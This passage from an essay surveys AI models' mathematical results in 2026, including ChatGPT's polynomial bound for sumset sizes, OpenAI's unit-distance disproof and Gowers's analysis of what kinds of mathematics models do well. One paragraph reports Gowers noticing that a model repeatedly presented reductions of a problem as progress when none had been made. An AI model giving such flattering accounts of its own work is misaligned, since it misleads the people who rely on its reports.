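| Write this up too | 31 min 40 s | A preprint proving a polynomial bound |

The total is 1 hour, 58 minutes and 45 seconds, about two thirds of it for the two preprints.

Rajagopal explained the mathematics in a guest section of the post. Some of his building blocks were geometric series such as {0, 1, 4, 16, 64}. Five numbers can have at most 70 different fourfold sums. This set has 67, because three pairs of sums coincide:

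1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 + 0 + 0 + 0,
4 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 16 + 0 + 0 + 0,
16 + 16 + 16 + 16 = 64 + 0 + 0 + 0.

The number of coincidences of this kind increases steadily with the length of the series, and Rajagopal's proof depended on this. But each term in the series is four times the one before, so the terms grow exponentially.

ChatGPT broke the chain into separate pairs. It took numbers u₁, u₂, ..., uᵣ and used

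G = {0, u₁, ..., uᵣ, 4u₁, ..., 4uᵣ}.

Each u still gives one coincidence, u + u + u + u = 4u + 0 + 0 + 0, but the next u need not be a multiple of the last, so the numbers need not grow exponentially. A set G of five numbers has two coincidences, while the geometric series has three. In general, G has about half as many coincidences as the series, but the number still grows in proportion to the size of the set, which is enough for the proof. For a second type of building block, ChatGPT left out the 0, so the first coincidences involve five terms on each side.

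The construction works only if the u's create no other coincidences, so ChatGPT drew them from a set in which two sums of at most h² terms are equal only if they have the same terms. The limit is h² because a sum of h elements of G can contain h multiples of the form mu, with m as large as h, and each counts as m copies of u. Results from the 1930s and 1960s give r such numbers below roughly r to the power h². Rajagopal described G as "half a geometric series squeezed into a polynomial interval".

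The full construction uses both types of block for several multipliers m, together with an evenly spaced run, an extra number and a set with no coincidences. It needs so many pieces because it must produce on the order of kʰ sizes, which requires at least that many different sets. For h = 2, varying the length of the run and the position of the extra number is enough. Each increase in h requires two more blocks of adjustable size.

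ChatGPT proved that for each fixed h, N(h, k) is bounded above by some power of k. Rajagopal worked out an explicit power, using a more efficient choice of the u's than ChatGPT's, and got N(h, k) ≤ k^(10h³) for large k. The earlier counting argument gives a lower bound of order kʰ. For h = 3, N(h, k) is therefore known only to lie between roughly k³ and k²⁷⁰, and k²⁷⁰ is smaller than the old exponential bound only when k is greater than about 700.

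### How much of it was ChatGPT's

Gowers did not check the proof for general h. He sent the first preprint to Nathanson, who forwarded it to Rajagopal. Rajagopal later judged the polynomial proof "almost certainly correct", in its ideas as well as line by line. He was the obvious person to check it, since most of it follows his own proof with different building blocks. The published version of his *Possible Sizes of Sumsets* (2025), which appeared in July 2026, includes a remark that ChatGPT proved the bound.

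Rajagopal called the first improvement "a routine modification" of his work, but said he would have been "very proud to come up with after a week or two of pondering" the idea behind the second, which was "completely original" as far as he could tell. This is one expert's opinion, formed within days, and the sets of u's were not new. In the same post, Gowers noted that clever arguments from LLMs often turn out to have precedents, but added that much good human mathematics also combines existing ideas. If Rajagopal is right, the idea seems to pass the test for joint authorship, which Gowers had said six months earlier that LLMs did not meet.

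The full headline of The Decoder's *Fields Medalist says ChatGPT 5.5 Pro delivered "PhD-level" math research* included the phrase "with zero human help", but Gowers had claimed only that his own mathematical input was zero. Rajagopal says that he asked ChatGPT, through Gowers, whether sets of polynomial size could imitate his geometric series. He had no idea whether such sets existed, but ChatGPT could tell from the question which part of a long proof to replace. Rajagopal's paper more accurately credits "light prompting" from Gowers and himself.

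Gowers rated the result as "a perfectly reasonable chapter in a combinatorics PhD". He would not call it amazing, because it relied heavily on Rajagopal's ideas, but a student would have needed a lot of time just to digest Rajagopal's paper and find the weak places. That seems fair, since many thesis chapters extend someone else's method.

The choice of problem limits the conclusion more. Gowers picked a source where he expected some easy questions, and he does not report how many he tried, so readers cannot tell from the post how often ChatGPT succeeds. The Decoder mentions a larger test of a different system, Google DeepMind's Aletheia, in which only 6.5 percent of the answers to 700 open problems were usable. It also cites the mathematician Terence Tao's warning that a problem can stay open for 50 years because nobody seriously tried it. Nathanson's questions about N(h, k) were recent,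 so few people are likely to have spent long on them.

Gowers also doubted that combinatorics was typical of mathematics. Combinatorialists usually start from a question and work back from it. Mathematicians in other areas may start from a set of ideas and see where they lead, which requires a sense of which observations are interesting. Gowers did not know how well LLMs would judge that.

### Students and credit

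Gowers worried most about the effect on beginners. Supervisors often start a PhD student on a fairly gentle open problem, and solving an officially open problem is very encouraging. If LLMs can solve gentle problems, he wrote, "that is no longer an option", and a newcomer would have to prove something that LLMs can't. He immediately qualified this, because students can use LLMs too and so really need to achieve with an LLM what it could not achieve alone. In his own recent collaborations, LLMs had been useful "without (yet) having game-changing ideas". Someone starting a PhD that autumn would finish in 2029 at the earliest, and he guessed that by then mathematical research would have changed "out of all recognition".

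Gowers thought it pointless to send ChatGPT's result to a journal, because nobody needed credit for it, though Rajagopal deserved credit for the framework. He suggested a separate repository that would accept only AI results that a mathematician had certified or, better, that a proof assistant had checked. He also doubted that anyone would call it a major achievement for a mathematician to solve a major problem by guiding an LLM that had the main ideas and did all the technical work. People may soon have to give up hope of attaching their name to a theorem for ever.

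Gowers still saw a point in struggling with hard problems. It gives an insight into problem-solving that reading other people's solutions doesn't, and he expected people with that insight to use AI better, much as people who can do arithmetic are better at noticing when a calculator's answer looks wrong. This somewhat weakens his worry about gentle problems. A student can learn from a problem that an LLM could also solve, as students have always learned from exercises with known answers, but loses the reward of being the first to solve it.

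How much that matters depends on what mathematics is for. One reader replied to Gowers that if a theorem's value lies in its use rather than its scarcity, a flood of new theorems is good news. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, wrote that students and researchers without permanent posts were "understandably" frightened, but that their worries did not entirely match reality. He thought part of the trouble was that mathematicians have never agreed whether their goal is human understanding or the discovery of new truths. When an LLM can solve a gentle problem, the problem loses most of its value as a discovery but little of its value for understanding.

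Gowers expected his comments to be out of date "in a matter of months". Soon afterwards an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a far better-known problem than Nathanson's. By 12 August Gowers was discussing ten more major problems that OpenAI had solved (*What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, 2026).

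## What kinds of mathematics the models do well: Gowers's view in 2026

The unit distance problem asks how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Paul Erdős raised it in 1946 and conjectured that the largest possible number grows only slightly faster than n, which means that for every ε > 0 it is below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this by constructing larger and larger sets with at least n^(1+ε) such pairs for one fixed ε. (In a version that mathematicians later worked out, ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any positive number will do.)

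Nine mathematicians, including Gowers, explained the construction and gave their opinions of it in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues). Gowers first heard of the result on a Zoom call and thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent the evening "adjusting my world view", because if a model could do that, "maybe it would be all over for mathematicians very soon". He learned from an email the next morning that it was a disproof, "which came as a big relief".

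He thought he had been relieved because a proof seemed to need a major new idea, like the ones Larry Guth and Nets Katz had brought to Erdős's related problem about the minimum number of different distances between n points. He could imagine a computer finding a counterexample, however, by "trying lots of things and at some point getting lucky", though he did not claim that this had happened.

### How many hints would an expert have needed?

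Erdős's construction was a square grid. Two grid points are √m apart when their horizontal and vertical separations, a and b, satisfy a² + b² = m. For m = 5 there are eight such steps from a point, because 5 = 1² + 2², the 1 and 2 can go in either order, and each can be positive or negative. For m = 65, which equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², there are 16, and for m = 5 × 13 × 17 = 1,105 there are 32. A point well inside a large grid therefore has 32 others at distance √1,105, and shrinking the grid turns that distance into 1. Each further prime of the right kind doubles the number of steps but requires a larger grid, so the number of unit distances among n points grows only a little faster than n. The OpenAI model replaced the whole numbers with richer number systems, and used increasingly complicated ones as the sets of points grew.

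Gowers tried to judge how difficult this was by asking how much help an expert would have needed. He and his colleagues in Cambridge had been discussing a measure of difficulty, roughly 2ᵏ + t, where k is the length in bits of a set of hints and t is the time an expert needs to rebuild the proof from them. The first term is 2ᵏ because an expert without the hints could try every string of k bits. Here the first two hints might be "look for a counterexample" and "take the best known construction and generalize it". Will Sawin, a co-author who knew the number theory better, suggested a third hint, to try a sequence of number systems of increasing degree while keeping certain primes bounded.

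The hint "Look for a counterexample" would normally be worth one bit. Gowers counted it as more, because most people believed the conjecture and it had never occurred to him to try to disprove it. Even so, he guessed, while admitting that he was "speculating wildly", that the whole sequence of hints was fairly short, and much shorter than the one that would have led an expert to Guth and Katz's proof. Nobody tested this guess by giving the hints to an expert who had not seen the answer, and any solution looks easier to reach once its steps are written down.

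Thomas Bloom, another of the nine, reached a similar view through different reasoning. To find the construction, a person would have had to spend a lot of time on the problem, try to disprove what Erdős believed, expect other number systems to help, and know enough class field theory to finish. Few people were likely to meet all four conditions, but the model could persist with the problem and apply the technical knowledge needed.

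Gowers still thought highly of the result. If a human had submitted it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most selective journals, he would have recommended acceptance "without any hesitation", and he thought no earlier AI proof came close. He also bet that models would soon solve many problems that people would find "hard to explain away as easier than expected with hindsight".

### Examples, counterexamples and theorems

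By August, OpenAI had announced solutions to ten major problems, which Gowers called "extraordinarily impressive". One was the first construction of a non-sofic group, a group that finite permutations cannot approximate in a certain sense. Another concerned colouring the lines between n points with k colours. If n is large enough, some triangle must have all its sides the same colour, and with two colours six points are enough. The model showed that the number of points needed grows faster than any exponential in k. Gowers had not necessarily expected to see this proved in his lifetime.

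He noticed that almost all the most famous AI results were examples or counterexamples. Besides these two, there were the results on the unit distance conjecture and the Jacobian conjecture, which says that polynomial maps of a certain kind always have polynomial inverses. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026) sorted AI's advances in mathematics in much the same way, into counterexamples and new uses of known techniques. Gowers pointed out that LLMs had also proved difficult general statements, though none yet as striking as their best counterexamples. He also questioned what it would mean for LLMs to have a special gift for counterexamples.

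Logical form doesn't supply an answer. Gowers compared a theorem of Ivan Vinogradov with a result that Efim Gluskin proved in 1981:

- Vinogradov: there is an N such that for every odd n ≥ N there are primes p, q and r with p + q + r = n.
- Gluskin: there is a c > 0 such that for every n there are n-dimensional normed spaces X and Y with d(X, Y) ≥ cn.

(Gowers leaves out the word "odd". Without it the statement would include Goldbach's conjecture for all large even numbers, which Vinogradov did not prove.)

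A normed space is ordinary n-dimensional space with a rule for measuring length. Its unit ball, the set of points of length at most 1, determines the rule. In the plane the ball can be a disc, a square or any other convex shape that is symmetric about the centre. The distance d(X, Y) between two spaces X and Y measures how different their balls remain after stretching and turning one to match the other as closely as possible. For a disc and a square it is √2, because the largest disc inside a square must grow by that factor to cover it. Fritz John had proved that every ball is within √n of the round one, so no two can be more than n apart. The standard shapes are only about √n apart, but Gluskin showed that the distance between two randomly chosen shapes is usually within a constant factor of n.

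Both statements have the pattern "there is ... for every ... there are", yet mathematicians call Vinogradov's result a theorem and Gluskin's an example. Gowers attributed the difference to which condition is hard to meet. In Vinogradov's result, the whole problem is getting three primes to add up to exactly n, whereas in Gluskin's it is easy to find two spaces of dimension n and the hard part is making them far apart.

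He also had the broader objection that mathematicians look for objects with given properties all the time, whatever they are trying to prove. For a proof by induction, for example, they may need a stronger statement that carries over from each case to the next, and finding that statement is an existence problem. Skill at existence problems would therefore help with nearly all of mathematics.

Gowers also reserves the word "counterexample" for an object that disproves something people had good reason to believe. By that rule the non-sofic group was an example, since he doubted that many experts had strongly believed all groups were sofic. A section title in OpenAI's paper calls it a counterexample. Whether the colouring result was a counterexample depended on who was judging. Gowers had once worked on an equivalent question, how many triangle-free graphs it takes to cover all the lines between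 n points. If each graph consists of the lines between two groups of points, k graphs can cover all the lines between 2ᵏ points. But the sides of a pentagon form one triangle-free graph and its diagonals another, so two graphs are enough for five points instead of four, and four graphs are enough for 25 instead of 16. He had looked for still better coverings, which turned out to be the right direction, so for him the model had found an example of something he weakly expected.

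### Many attempts and a "nose" for progress

Gowers thought the pattern might come from two less mysterious strengths. LLMs know a great deal of mathematics, and they work so fast that they can fail many times before they succeed. So they should do well when the best method is to try many ideas, none of them especially new, until one works. As evidence he cited the reactions of experts, who were often amazed at first and then decided that a suitable person with "the right small hint" could have found the approach quite easily. This evidence has the same weakness as his hints for the unit distance problem, because the experts were judging answers they had already seen.

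He listed eight ways to look for an example and expected four of them to suit LLMs:

- trying off-the-shelf examples;
- building an object bit by bit to meet an endless list of easy conditions;
- choosing an object at random;
- showing that almost every object works.

Three other methods depend more on judging whether an approach is making progress. One is to leave the object unspecified and work out what properties it needs, the opposite of GPT-4's habit in 2023 of naming an object first. Another is to try to prove that no such object exists and see where the attempt fails. The third is to make a guess in order to learn what is wrong with it. The eighth method is to combine standard pieces, which is roughly how ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had answered Nathanson's question. Gowers did not say which group it belongs to.

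So Gowers expected that if people kept an advantage, it would be on problems with a deep search tree. With ten options at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ routes, and a computer trying a million a second would need about three million years to try them all. Someone who can safely reject eight of the ten options at each step has about a million routes left, which the same computer could try in a second. Gowers called this ability a "nose". He stressed that the problem would have to meet quite strict conditions, because the tree must be too large to search by combining brute force with moderate mathematical skill, yet still manageable for a person who prunes well.

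His own sessions with ChatGPT 5.6 Pro gave him "a distinct impression" that it didn't quite have this ability yet. When he discussed open problems with it, it often suggested approaches that seemed promising until he thought about them carefully. It would also report that it had not answered his question but had reduced it to a narrower and more precise one, which sounded encouraging "until it has happened five times without any obvious progress having been made". He did not publish the conversations or name the problems, so readers cannot check his impression as they could his comments on GPT-4. Mathematicians also make reductions that lead nowhere, and on an open problem it is hard to tell in advance which ones will, but Gowers noticed that the model kept presenting its own as progress.

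Gowers saw two reasons why models might not develop a nose for promising approaches simply by growing larger. First, they train largely on tidied-up proofs that hide how anyone found them, a complaint he had made since 2023. Second, a model that can search widely has less need than a person to rule out unpromising approaches, so its methods might work well until there were too many branches even for a computer.

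Gowers acknowledged that people, too, learn little about research from published proofs, and pick it up by doing it. He took this as a difference between people and LLMs, but the difference is smaller than it looks, since a model rewarded in training for reaching solutions also learns from its own attempts. He suggested changing the reward so that a model would lose marks for exploring too many dead ends or for taking the answer from the literature. He did not rule out that a nose would emerge within a year or two, and thought that LLMs would probably overcome the remaining obstacles "quite soon".

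Testing any of this is difficult because an idea that seems to require deep thought may come from someone else's work in the training text. Gowers proposed giving a carefully designed set of problems to weaker models that had seen little of the mathematical literature, then looking at what the solved problems had in common. This would reduce the risk that the models were reusing ideas from the literature. But the experiment would miss a mathematical instinct that appears only in the largest models, so a negative result would be weak evidence about them.

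He also said that a proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem would convince him. The problem concerns strings of n digits, each of which is 0, 1 or 2. Three different strings form a line if, in every position, their digits are either all the same or all different. A cap set is a set of strings that contains no lines, and the problem is to find how large it can be. For n = 2 the maximum is four of the nine strings, for example 00, 01, 10 and 11. For decades mathematicians could show only that the largest cap sets are smaller than the total, 3ⁿ, by a factor that grows like a modest power of n. Then Jordan Ellenberg and Dion Gijswijt, using a new idea of Ernie Croot, Vsevolod Lev and Péter Pál Pach, lowered the bound to about 2.756ⁿ with a short argument about polynomials. Gowers recalled that the method was "utterly different from anything I had thought about trying",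 and that other mathematicians rushed to see what else it could do. He wanted an LLM to find a method that was surprising in this way, hard to stumble on by accident, and beautiful and natural with hindsight.

Some readers took this as a dismissal of LLMs. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* said Gowers had been "flattened into a sceptic", and cited The Decoder's summary, in which top mathematicians called LLMs strong calculators but poor creative thinkers. Gowers had written that he made no claim of the form "LLMs will never be able to do X".

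### The results of autumn 2026

Five weeks later, in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) wrote that LLMs could now prove interesting theorems without his group's insights into how people do it, so "one of the main motivations for our work has disappeared". He called this swallowing the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's name for the way general methods with more computing power keep overtaking methods built on human knowledge. Gowers still thought it valuable to understand how people find proofs. He also disclosed that OpenAI gave him early access to some models and free use of its Pro models, but had never paid him.

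In August Gowers had argued that LLMs were not yet better than people at every part of mathematics, because if they were, their speed would have produced "much more of a flood of results". The flood came on 6 October, when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, according to Häggström's *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that the company had given its model about 4,000 open problems and obtained results on 372, of which 63 percent were full solutions. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. The model failed on about nine problems in ten, but nobody else had solved those either, so the failures are not evidence that people are better.

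Only 78 of the 372 results (21 percent) were counterexamples, and most were general proofs. This is hard to reconcile with a special gift for counterexamples, although the share also depends on how many of the 4,000 problems a counterexample could settle. The figures are still consistent with Gowers's own explanation, because wide knowledge and many attempts can lead to a proof as well as to a counterexample.

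Such a count also depends on the kind of decision Gowers had worried about, such as whether to call a result a counterexample. OpenAI had called the non-sofic group one, and Gowers would not have. In December, djbinder (2026) wrote in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that frontier AI systems had "become superhuman at finding solutions to open mathematical problems", but a system could do that either by pruning well or by trying far more routes than a person can.

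Specialists' comments on the methods are more useful for Gowers's question. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer said that two of OpenAI's "deeply creative solutions" used one of his own favourite tricks, which replaces a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory. The trick was already in print, which fits Gowers's account of wide knowledge. But the two problems "could not be farther apart", and Sauer was "stunned" to see it used there. Recognising where a known trick will work is at least part of what Gowers meant by a nose. In *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it* (2026), Calegari also found "tremendous ideas" in the papers, though he thought the papers were terribly written. He added that they had made hardly any progress on the central problems of the Langlands program, a vast set of conjectures linking number theory with other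 fields.

The hardest case for the August argument came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is that certain zeros of the zeta function, which control how evenly the primes are spread, all lie on a single line. Aaronson (2026) noted in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that AI had already confined the zeros to within 3/8 of that line. Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean. Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians ran it through several proof-checkers and announced the next day that every step was valid.

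This result is a general theorem, not a counterexample, and people had named the problem in advance. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky on why that matters. Yudkowsky thought one could no longer explain AI's successes by saying that it was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it, though that had been a reasonable possibility to raise after earlier successes. Gowers's bet in May, that results would soon be hard to explain away, has held up better than his August remark that the models' best theorems fell short of their best counterexamples.

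It is unclear whether the Riemann proof is the sign Gowers asked for. Häggström puts the AI's written explanation at more than 250,000 pages, whereas the cap-set argument was short enough for specialists to absorb and reuse almost at once. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should give people insight and that the AI proofs have not done so. Their definition of proof seems too strict, because it would exclude a correct argument that nobody had yet understood, but Gowers's sign does depend on what people come to see in a method. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, compared the event to Move 37, the move in AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol that looked like a mistake but that Go players soon came to admire. Mathematicians have not yet had time to decide whether they admire the Riemann proof in the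 same way.

Gowers said his sign would convince him, but a model could be good at judging which steps to try without ever passing that test. Nobody could reach a proof of this length by trying steps blindly, so something must have narrowed the search. Alpöge may have done some of this, since Häggström credits his "judicious and patient prompting". The proof may yet meet Gowers's standard if specialists can reduce its 250,000 pages to an idea they can teach. If they find thousands of familiar arguments joined together, it will be the largest example so far of the style he described in August.
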